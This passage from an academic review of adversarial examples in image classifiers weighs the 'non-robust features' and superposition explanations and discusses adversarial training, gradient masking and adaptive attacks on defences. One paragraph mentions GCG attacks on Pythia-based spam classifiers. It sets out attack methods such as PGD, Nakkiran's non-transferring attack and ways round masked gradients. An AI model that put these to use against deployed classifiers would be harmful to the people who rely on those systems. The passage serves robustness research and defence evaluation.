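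Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found a similar weakness with AutoAttack and concluded that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues instead argue that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. They rebuilt the images again, using the features of the network trained on the first rebuilt set. The new images looked like those made from an ordinary network and no longer resembled the classes on their labels. Combinations of non-robust features can apparently imitate a robust network's features, and ordinary training on the rebuilt images finds those combinations.

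### Training on labels that look wrong

The better-known experiment keeps the original images almost unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, chose a target class for each image, usually a wrong one, and used PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make the network assign that class. They then labeled each altered image with its target class. In one version, they picked the target at random from all the classes, so the labels look meaningless to a person. In the other, they always took the next class in the list, so a person sees consistently wrong labels, with every altered bird labeled "cat" and every altered cat labeled "deer".

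They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and about 11 per cent on the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
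| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

From an altered bird labelled "cat", a network could learn to associate the label with either the visible bird or the faint pattern that PGD added. Both rules fit the shifted training set, but they give different labels to a real photograph of a cat. The rule based on the visible animal gives "deer", because cats were labelled "deer" during training. The rule based on the faint pattern gives "cat", but only if real cats contain that pattern too. If PGD had merely exploited a quirk of the first network, real cats would not contain the pattern, and learning it would not help on ordinary test images. The accuracy of 43.7 per cent is therefore strong evidence that useful non-robust features exist in CIFAR-10 and that standard attacks change them.

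To see which rule the networks had learned, Ilyas and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 test images against the shifted labels. The network gave the true class for 43.7 per cent of the images and the shifted class for 16.2 per cent. When they made the training set by attacking an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the true class for only 5.8 per cent and the shifted class for 65.5 per cent, as would be expected if attacks on a robust network leave few useful patterns to learn. Crawford and colleagues repeated the original experiment and got accuracies of 62.0 per cent with random labels and 33.4 per cent with shifted ones.

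The online journal *Distill* published replies to the paper in August 2019, together with its authors' answers. Eric Wallace suggested that the second network was distilling the first, or learning to imitate it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) partly agree in their answers, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They argue that the second network can't be copying weights, because the experiment works across different network designs, but that their hypothesis predicts it will copy features. In their example, a mediocre network labels a horse on grass as "frog" because frogs often appear against green. A second network that learns from such labels will associate green with frogs and so get some real frogs right. The second network would fail on real images if the copied features didn't predict their labels.

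### Did visible features leak into the random-label images?

The random-label result is less clear than the shifted-label one, because PGD can also strengthen robust features slightly. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. If the labels are random, half the images labelled "cat" are cats, whose value rises to 1.1, and half are dogs, whose value rises to −0.9. The feature then averages 0.1 across images labelled "cat" and −0.1 across images labelled "dog", so it weakly predicts the label in the right direction. If the labels are swapped instead, every image labelled "cat" is a dog with a value of −0.9, and a network that learns from this feature will misclassify real cats.

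Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten features from a robust linear classifier. Because the features are linear, he could calculate exactly how much an attack could change them. A classifier using only these features reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-label set, and 6.81 per cent after training on the shifted-label set. The total accuracy for the random-label set is 63.3 per cent; the 88 per cent that Goh gives for comparison is the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The 23.5 per cent is a lower bound on what robust features can contribute, since more complicated ones could add to it. The 6.81 per cent is worse than guessing, so Goh found no leakage in the shifted-label set and thought it plausible that non-robust features account for most of its accuracy.

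Leakage matters for later replications that used only random labels. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-label version on five collections of small medical images, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The new networks' balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 59.24 per cent on tissue images, where guessing gives 11 per cent, and 81.62 per cent on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50 per cent. These results extend the experiment well beyond everyday photographs, but robust features may account for part of the scores, so a shifted-label version would be a better test.

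### Adversarial examples that teach almost nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find adversarial examples without useful features. His reasoning was that PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and part of that gradient points towards real properties of the class. An attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane, for instance, may make the picture slightly bluer because aeroplanes often appear against the sky. To avoid this, he trained ten more networks of the same design, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting points. For a target network f, an image x of class y and a target class t, his attack minimises

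L(f, x + δ, t) + average of L(f_i, x + δ, y).

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the right one. Changing a feature shared by all the networks raises the second term, so the search favours changes that affect only f.

The table compares this attack with PGD on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 2.5 in the L2 norm. The first two columns of figures show how often f and a newly trained network that the attack had not used gave the altered images the target label. For the last two columns, Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with each attack and tested the resulting network on ordinary images. All figures are percentages.

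| Attack | Success on f | Transfer to a new network | Trained on the altered images: true class | Trained on the altered images: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's examples fool f almost as often as PGD's, but they hardly ever fool another network. A new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes. Its accuracy of 2.5 per cent is below chance because it has learned the visible rule and usually predicts the next class. Crawford and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the experiment. Accuracy on the true classes fell from 33.4 to 7.8 per cent with shifted labels and from 62.0 to 11.3 per cent with random ones.

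In their reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues reported that their shifted-label network followed the faint patterns more than the visible objects, by 43.7 to 16.2 per cent. In Nakkiran's L-infinity PGD experiment, the network followed the visible objects more, with 23.7 per cent for the true class and 40.4 per cent for the next one. A network can learn non-robust features even when the robust ones indicate a different class, but whether it relies on them more depends on the attack and the perturbation budget.

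Engstrom and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can be bugs and said they had never meant to deny it; a footnote in the original paper mentions that other causes are possible. They maintained that fixing the bugs would not make networks robust as long as the data contain useful non-robust features and training allows networks to use them. That conclusion is compatible with Nakkiran's experiment. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) still argues for a stronger version of the feature theory, in which attacks can only work by changing non-robust features, and Nakkiran's examples contradict it.

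### Fragility without fragile features

Nakkiran also built a task that, he argued, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus random noise of up to 0.1. Ten per cent of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white under any L-infinity change of up to 0.9. But Nakkiran also trained a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, until it fitted 99.9 per cent of 10,000 training images. A change of 0.01 could then switch the network's label for almost every test image.

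The network had to fit about a thousand wrong labels, and a wrongly labelled white image differs from the other white images only in its pixel noise. To fit such an image, the network must change its output sharply over a very small distance. Both the wrong labels and the pixel noise are necessary, since without pixel noise all white images would be identical and no network could give them different labels. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, because it had learned the difference between black and white but had not yet memorised the wrong labels. This is an example of the fragility that Tanay and Griffin had conjectured overfitting could cause.

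Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the example and added that it shows ordinary training does not make networks fragile on every data set. Without label noise or overfitting, ordinary training on these images gives a robust network.

### Is the definition empty?

Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature, calling it vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. The definition lets any function count as a feature. Given a robust feature, one can define a second function that has the same value on every real image but the opposite sign on altered images that never occur naturally. This function is just as useful on the same data but completely non-robust. Whether non-robust features exist under the definition therefore depends more on which functions are allowed than on the images.

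Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, made a related point with linear features, whose usefulness under attack is their ordinary usefulness minus a penalty for how far an attacker can move them within the budget. A useful but non-robust feature can be made by adding up many weak features, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, or by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. If the two features in the mixture are uncorrelated and have equal weight, and the robust one has a usefulness of 0.9, the mixture has a usefulness of about 0.64, but an attacker who can move the useless part far enough can still reverse the mixture. Both constructions meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although the fragile part of the mixture contains no information about the label.

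Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows such mixtures and called a more precise definition important future work. But they argued that their experiment rules out the mixtures as an explanation. If PGD had changed only the useless part of such mixtures, the shifted-label images would have contained no correct information about the target class, and the new network would have failed on real images. Goh had also noted that the shifted-label experiment distinguishes the two cases. The evidence for non-robust features therefore rests more on the experiment than on the definition, and the experiment requires only a pattern that predicts the labels of real images and that a small change can add or reverse.

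### Why adversarial examples transfer

If several networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack that changes those features in one network should also fool the others. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the shifted-label images they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that scored highest on ordinary test images after this training. Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's examples to this comparison and found that they fitted the trend, since they almost never fooled other networks and networks trained on them learned almost nothing.

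The link between transfer and learning is fairly convincing, but it does not show that features in the data are the only cause of transfer. Architectures similar to ResNet-50 might share its weaknesses for another reason, such as storing overlapping features in similar ways. They would then also learn more quickly from images made to exploit those weaknesses.

Li and colleagues compared supervised classifiers with networks that learn without labels, by matching different views of the same image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised classifiers with three different designs, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they had the same design.

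They also trained each kind of network on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from an ordinary supervised network's features, then fitted a linear classifier to what it had learned. The lowest accuracy among the four methods, as a fraction of the accuracy after training on the original images, was 0.307 for these images and 0.791 for images rebuilt from a robust network's features.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning rather than really useful features. This conclusion depends partly on what "useful" means. A pattern that predicts the labels of new photographs is useful to a classifier, even if it doesn't help a network that fills in missing patches. But their results count against the idea that any two networks trained on the same images will learn the same non-robust features.

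### How many adversarial examples use features?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the proportion. They call an adversarial example a bug if it does not depend on adding or removing features of the data. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting points and averaged the outputs of these four. They then measured how far an adversarial change moved this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions. To get a score, they divided this by the typical distance between real images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the change moves the other networks' average output as far as replacing, for example, a real cat with a real deer typically would. A score near 0 means that the change fooled only the attacked network.

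They applied targeted PGD to a ResNet-50 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and scored only the attacks that succeeded.

| L-infinity budget | Images still correctly classified (%) | Successful examples scoring below 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 14.5 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

At the smallest budget, most successful examples hardly affected the other networks, but at 8/255 almost none had so little effect. On average, an attacker needed a change of about 0.013, or a little over 3/255, to alter the features that the networks shared. This agrees with the MNIST results of Szegedy and colleagues, whose adversarial examples transferred much more often once the changes were enlarged. For an adversarially trained network, 36.6 per cent of the successful examples at 8/255 still scored below 0.1.

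Two further results suggest that bugs are a separate weakness. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary PGD examples kept their target label about 95 per cent of the time, while about 86 per cent of examples made with Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly. At 3/255, it cut the share of low-scoring examples from 39.6 to 16.2 per cent, but the change needed to alter the shared features stayed at about 0.013.

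The score measures features only indirectly, by whether other networks of the same design react. A useful feature that only one network had learned would therefore count as a bug, and a flaw shared by all of them as a feature. Crawford and colleagues expect most examples to lie on a spectrum between bugs and features, and the limit of 0.1 is a matter of judgment.

The proportions also cover only the examples that PGD finds. At 8/255, 0.2 per cent of its successful examples scored below 0.1, but at the same budget Nakkiran's attack fooled its target on 98.6 per cent of images with changes that almost never transferred. Both kinds of adversarial example therefore seem to exist close to nearly every CIFAR-10 image. How often an attack finds each kind depends on its search method and budget, so the share that PGD finds does not measure how much of a network's vulnerability would remain without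 its non-robust features.

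## Experiments on how networks store features

The relabelling experiments show what a new network can learn from adversarial examples, but not what happens inside the network under attack. To explain that, other researchers propose that a layer often stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and that attackers exploit the overlaps. They use "feature" more narrowly than Ilyas and colleagues do, to mean a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations.

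### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each one a unit vector in the plane, **a**, **b** and **c**, at 120 degrees to the other two. If the features are present in amounts x_A, x_B and x_C, the layer's activations are

**h** = x_A **a** + x_B **b** + x_C **c**.

A later layer reads off feature A by computing **a**·**h**. Any two of the vectors have a dot product of cos 120° = −½, so the result is

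**a**·**h** = x_A − ½x_B − ½x_C.

If only B is present, with a value of 1, the readouts for A, B and C are −½, 1 and −½. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the input exactly. The scheme works well when features are sparse, so that few are present at once. It fails completely if all three are present in equal amounts, because their vectors sum to zero.

Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and the unwanted terms in x_B and x_C are called interference. If an input contains B and C but not A, lowering B and C by δ each raises the readout of A by δ, although A is still absent. With three neurons and three perpendicular vectors, the readout of A would not change.

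The effect grows with the number of overlapping features. If feature A overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, changing each of those by 0.05 in the harmful direction moves A's readout by 0.5, ten times as far as changing A itself by 0.05. This is the same linear argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made, with overlaps in place of weights.

### Changing superposition in toy models

The idea comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values x into a narrow layer and rebuild it as

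x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where each column of W is the direction of one feature. Each value was zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. When features were always present, the network stored only as many as it had dimensions. As they became rarer, it stored more, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more complicated arrangements. Elhage and colleagues also reported preliminary evidence of a link to adversarial examples.

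Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated and extended that test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights in W divided by 20, which is roughly the number of features per dimension because each stored feature has a length of about 1. The attacker could change an input by 10 per cent of the average input length, in the L2 norm, and tried to make the rebuilt list as wrong as possible. When the attacks targeted single output features, as those of Elhage and colleagues had, vulnerability and features per dimension correlated at about 0.99 across networks with different sparsity.

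With a more standard gradient attack, vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a sharp dip where features formed opposite pairs. In that arrangement each feature overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has fewer overlaps to exploit.

Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse direction by adversarially training networks at the same sparsity levels. These networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust network.

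Neither test changes only superposition. Sparser data also contain different inputs, and a network that stores more features gives an attacker more features to manipulate, whether or not they overlap. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should by itself make networks trained on sparser data look more robust, not less. Adversarially trained networks had less superposition on the same data, but they were also trained directly against the attack. They were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to how the features are arranged.

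### Robust ResNet18 networks

Gorton and Lewis could run the test in only one direction on real images, because they had no way to change superposition in a trained image classifier. They instead compared ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5.

Nobody knows the true features of the networks Gorton and Lewis studied, so they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs a layer's activations from a few of them at a time. Gorton and Lewis reasoned that more superposition should make reconstruction harder. With 8, 16 or 32 active directions, the reconstruction error was consistently lower for the more robust networks.

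They say they know of no other change that could lower the error, but adversarial training might also lower it by making a network ignore fine texture. Activations that carry less information could be easier to rebuild even if no features overlapped.

They also counted active dictionary features. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 on average and PGD examples 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. FGSM examples, however, activated only 128. Part of the increase for PGD may occur because autoencoders work less well on any input unlike their training images.

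### Predicting an attack from the arrangement

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), the final version of Stevinson's 2025 paper, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues controlled superposition more directly. Their artificial task has k classes, and each input contains several numbers for each class. The correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest total. A linear network has to compress the input into m dimensions and then compute k scores, so the class directions must overlap when m is smaller than k. Because the labelling rule is exact, the researchers could recompute the true label after each attack and count only attacks that changed the network's answer but not the true label.

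For an attack from class s to class t, the most effective change of a given L2 size is proportional to

Wᵀ(**w**_t − **w**_s),

where W is the compressing matrix and **w**_c is the direction along which the network reads class c. PGD's changes had a cosine similarity with this formula of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions scored about zero.

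PGD and the formula would agree even without superposition, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores, had a similarity of 0.55 in the largest setting.

Superposition determines which inputs the formula changes. An attack from class s to class t alters only the numbers belonging to s and t if all class directions are perpendicular, but it also alters numbers belonging to unrelated classes if the directions overlap. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's numbers.

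They also found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts when m equalled k. With m fixed at 2, robust accuracy fell from 98.7 per cent for two classes to 11.1 per cent for eight. Adding classes also brings the largest totals closer together, which makes the task harder in itself, so a fairer comparison keeps the number of classes similar. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for eight classes in two dimensions, so crowding causes most of the vulnerability in this task.

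The formula also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't change the best attack. Two networks that arrange their features in the same way should therefore share adversarial examples, even if no individual neurons match.

Stevinson and colleagues varied the arrangement by changing which features tended to occur together in the training data. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared all 45 pairs. The similarity figures below are for six classes in two dimensions, and a value of 1 means the arrangements are identical.

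| Features in the training data | Similarity of arrangement | Attacks that transferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5 |
| Linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33 |
| Linked in a ring, each class with its neighbours | 0.92 | 98 |

The result for independent features is the most informative, because those networks had learned the same task from the same kind of data, but almost none of their adversarial examples transferred. Networks can evidently use the same features and still have different weaknesses, which a theory based on the data alone would not predict. Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which fooled one CIFAR-10 network and almost no others, might exploit overlaps specific to that network, though nobody has checked.

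### The same test on photographs

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. For each successful attack, they calculated how much the pixel change raised or lowered each class's score, and compared this with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes because those would have matched the prediction automatically. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps.

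The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with attacks at an L-infinity budget of 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between class directions.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Overlap | Correlation with prediction | Unaltered accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

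The correlation fell steadily as the layer widened, and the same pattern appeared with CIFAR-100, two other image collections and two other network designs. Part of this pattern is to be expected, however, because an attack can change a two-dimensional layer's output in only a few directions, so any change that moves an image from one class to another tends to push the remaining scores in the predicted way.

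The small gain in robust accuracy is the more serious problem. In the artificial task, giving every class its own dimension removed the adversarial examples. Here it removed most of the overlap but raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 points. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the narrowest network still classified about 20 per cent correctly under attack, and the widest 15 per cent.

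Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2 to 77.2 per cent as the layer widened. Their argument is reasonable, but the figures also show that overlap in the last layer is not the main reason these classifiers fail. Earlier layers may still hold many features in superposition, and the experiment did not control the overlap there.

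Stronger weight decay can produce the effect without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The overlaps were also similar between networks trained from different starting points, apparently because the networks confused the same classes. When the researchers started from a network already trained on millions of ImageNet photographs, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly and the shared arrangement disappeared. If overlaps in this layer govern transfer, attacks should transfer less well between such networks, but the study reports no transfer rates for its image classifiers.

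### Does adversarial training always reduce superposition?

If superposition causes vulnerability, it should decrease as networks become more robust. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that whether it does depends on the task and the size of the network.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated p_i, the share of total activation that belongs to dictionary feature i. The number of effective features is then

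F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount.

With PGD training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the number of effective features as much as doubled on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60 per cent on ten-class tasks. Very small networks lost features and large ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers gained up to four times as many.

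This rules out the simple claim that a network can only become robust by reducing superposition. It need not contradict the ResNet18 results of Gorton and Lewis, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and may be hard enough that a network of that size has to discard features. The superposition account could also survive if the arrangement of features matters more than their number, as the dip for opposite pairs suggests. But in that case, a lower feature count is no longer strong evidence for the account.

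The measurements are uncertain. Bereska and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several or produce features that the network does not use, and that its settings affect the count. They recommend comparing networks measured in the same way and not treating F as a literal number of features. The simpler measure from the toy models cannot replace F in most networks, because rescaling a layer's weights changes that measure even when compensating changes elsewhere leave every decision the same.

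Findings on network shape are another difficulty for the superposition explanation. In 2022, Huang and colleagues reported that deep, narrow networks were harder to fool than shallow, wide ones of similar size and accuracy. The opposite should be true if narrow layers have to pack features more tightly. This objection is not decisive, since a deep network can spread its features over more layers, and nobody has shown that the deep networks in that comparison had more superposition.

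### Another level, or a rival?

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's robustness in terms of the data and the perturbation budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that robustness also depends on the network, because the same feature can be safe if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that decide the label and fragile if it overlaps with them.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts. In his toy model, 30 of the 100 features had values up to 6, and the other 70, which he called non-robust, had values up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels he tested, which reduced superposition. An ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

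The clear result depends heavily on the experiment's design. The attack's budget was 10 per cent of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is five times the largest value a small feature could take, so storing small features was of little use under attack. Because the network's task was to rebuild its input, these features also did not predict any label, so the experiment does not reproduce non-robust features in the original sense.

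The three-feature example connects superposition more closely to non-robust features. The readout x_A − ½x_B − ½x_C mixes a useful signal for A with unrelated signals, which is one of Goh's two ways of constructing a useful, non-robust feature. Superposition would explain why a network computes such mixtures, and to that extent the two accounts describe the same errors at different levels.

But mixtures of this kind cannot explain the shifted-label experiment, as Engstrom and colleagues argued in reply to Goh. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered images contain overlapping combinations of useful features. This could explain the experiment if the overlapping features tend to occur with the target class, but then the data must still contain fragile patterns that predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

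Adversarial examples can also occur without superposition, as Stevinson and colleagues accept. Szegedy and colleagues fooled linear MNIST classifiers, even though these have far more inputs than classes. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues studied, any highly accurate classifier is fragile, no matter how many dimensions it has for storing features.

Nobody has yet managed to reduce superposition in every layer of a full-size image classifier while keeping the training images and the ordinary training loss the same. Doing so would help distinguish between the two accounts. Robust accuracy should rise substantially if interference is the main cause. If the main cause is fragile patterns in the photographs, a network with room to store each pattern separately would still use them, and an attacker could still reverse them.

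## Robust training and attacks on defences as tests of the explanations

A defence against adversarial examples is also an experiment that can refute explanations of why they occur. Researchers change the training data, the loss or the network, then attack the result to see whether adversarial examples have become harder to find. If networks were linear over the whole perturbation budget, FGSM would always find the worst change, and training against FGSM would be enough. If the cause were a shortage of images, adding images should raise robust accuracy. Robustness is hard to measure, though, because an attack that fails may only have searched badly. Many early defences looked successful for that reason.

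### Training against one step and against many

Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent after ordinary training. The table shows how the adversarially trained network performed under attack.

| Attack | Network used to make the altered images | Correct (%) |
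|---|---|---|
| FGSM | The trained network itself | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | The trained network itself | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | The trained network itself | 45.8 |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2 |
| PGD, 7 steps | The same design after ordinary training | 86.0 |

The result has held up well. In late 2020, the public ranking website RobustBench, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed a version of this network at 44.04 per cent under AutoAttack, less than two points below the original figure, while an ordinary network scored zero.

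Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained against FGSM at large budgets overfitted to the narrow set of examples that one gradient step produces. It did poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness against PGD. At smaller budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD found similar examples, so FGSM was a reasonable attack to train against. The loss therefore seems nearly linear over short distances, and a network trained against FGSM can learn to curve its loss so that the first gradient points the wrong way.

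Something similar happens with text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses the adversarial training of spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The target was to cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for words that change the label, to 10 per cent. No classifier of any size reached this target after training with a weaker attack that inserts random tokens.

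The success of robust training also depends on network size. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks reached a lower loss on adversarial examples. A robust boundary has to stay some distance from every image, so it plausibly takes more parameters to represent.

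### Defences that hid the gradient

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels before the network sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The evaluator therefore records excellent robust accuracy, even though adversarial examples still exist. The levels are 17/255 apart, and a budget of 8/255 is enough to push 16 of every 17 possible grey values (apart from those at the ends of the range) across a rounding threshold. Each crossing moves the network's input by 17/255, about twice the budget, so the defence may even have made adversarial examples easier to produce.

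Some defences appear robust only because they mask the gradients that attacks use. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at one conference as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly, using fairly simple workarounds. For steps such as rounding, they ran the defence normally but computed the gradient as if the step did nothing. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a long chain of computation made the gradient vanish, they rewrote the problem in variables that avoided the chain. PGD training was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking.

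Masking can be recognised by results that would be impossible if the attack had searched properly. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should not do better. An attack with many steps should not do worse than one with a single step, and a large enough budget should bring accuracy to zero, since the attacker could turn every image grey. In the table above, the network of Mądry and colleagues passes the first two checks. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that automates this kind of screening and flags white-box and black-box results that differ by more than 0.15.

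The measured robustness of recent defences depends heavily on the attack used to test them. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) reports that adding noise and a smoothing filter in front of adversarially trained networks raised robust accuracy by 6 to 9 per cent under standard AutoAttack. The gain was only 2 to 6 per cent under the more computationally demanding version that averages over the randomness, so part of the apparent protection came from making the gradient noisy.

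Testing a defence with random search alone can be just as misleading. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) includes a face-recognition network with a defence meant to keep its training data private. The network classified 95.0 per cent of unaltered faces correctly, and 88.8 per cent under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The strongest single attack in AutoAttack left 0.9 per cent correct, and AutoAttack's four attacks together left none. Every attack had a budget of 0.031.

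### Attacks made for one defence

The obvious remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. By 2020 most researchers proposing a defence tried to test it with one. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless got past all thirteen recent defences they examined. The original evaluators had often adapted an existing attack without asking which part of the defence was stopping it. No single attack strategy worked on all thirteen, so an evaluator has to understand how a defence works before trusting its reported robustness.

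AutoAttack is a compromise that needs no tuning and lets researchers compare networks. It was enough to show that the four lowest defences in the 2020 ranking, all from 2019 and 2020, had robust accuracies between 0 and 1.35 per cent, about the same as no defence. RobustBench admits only networks with usable gradients, no randomness and no internal optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The project still invites adaptive attacks on its entries and records the lowest accuracy anyone finds.

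PGD also produces a path, and some researchers have hoped to learn more from it than from the final label. Durgule (2026) tested this in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* with a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with each figure the worst of three runs of 20-step PGD.

| Training | Unaltered | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
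| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves during the attack, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor measure of robustness, and that the number of steps before the label changes distinguishes the networks better. But he recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves. It is safer to conclude that results at one budget are a poor guide to results at a larger one.

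Durgule's measurement of gradient directions is more useful. Between the first steps of the attack, the gradient's direction stayed fairly steady in the network trained at 0.1 (average cosine 0.758) but changed a lot in the one trained at 0.2 (0.198). Robustness under PGD evidently doesn't require a steady gradient. But an unsteady gradient could also mean that PGD is searching badly, and Durgule leaves AutoAttack for future work, so 68.24 per cent may be too high.

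### A guarantee from random noise

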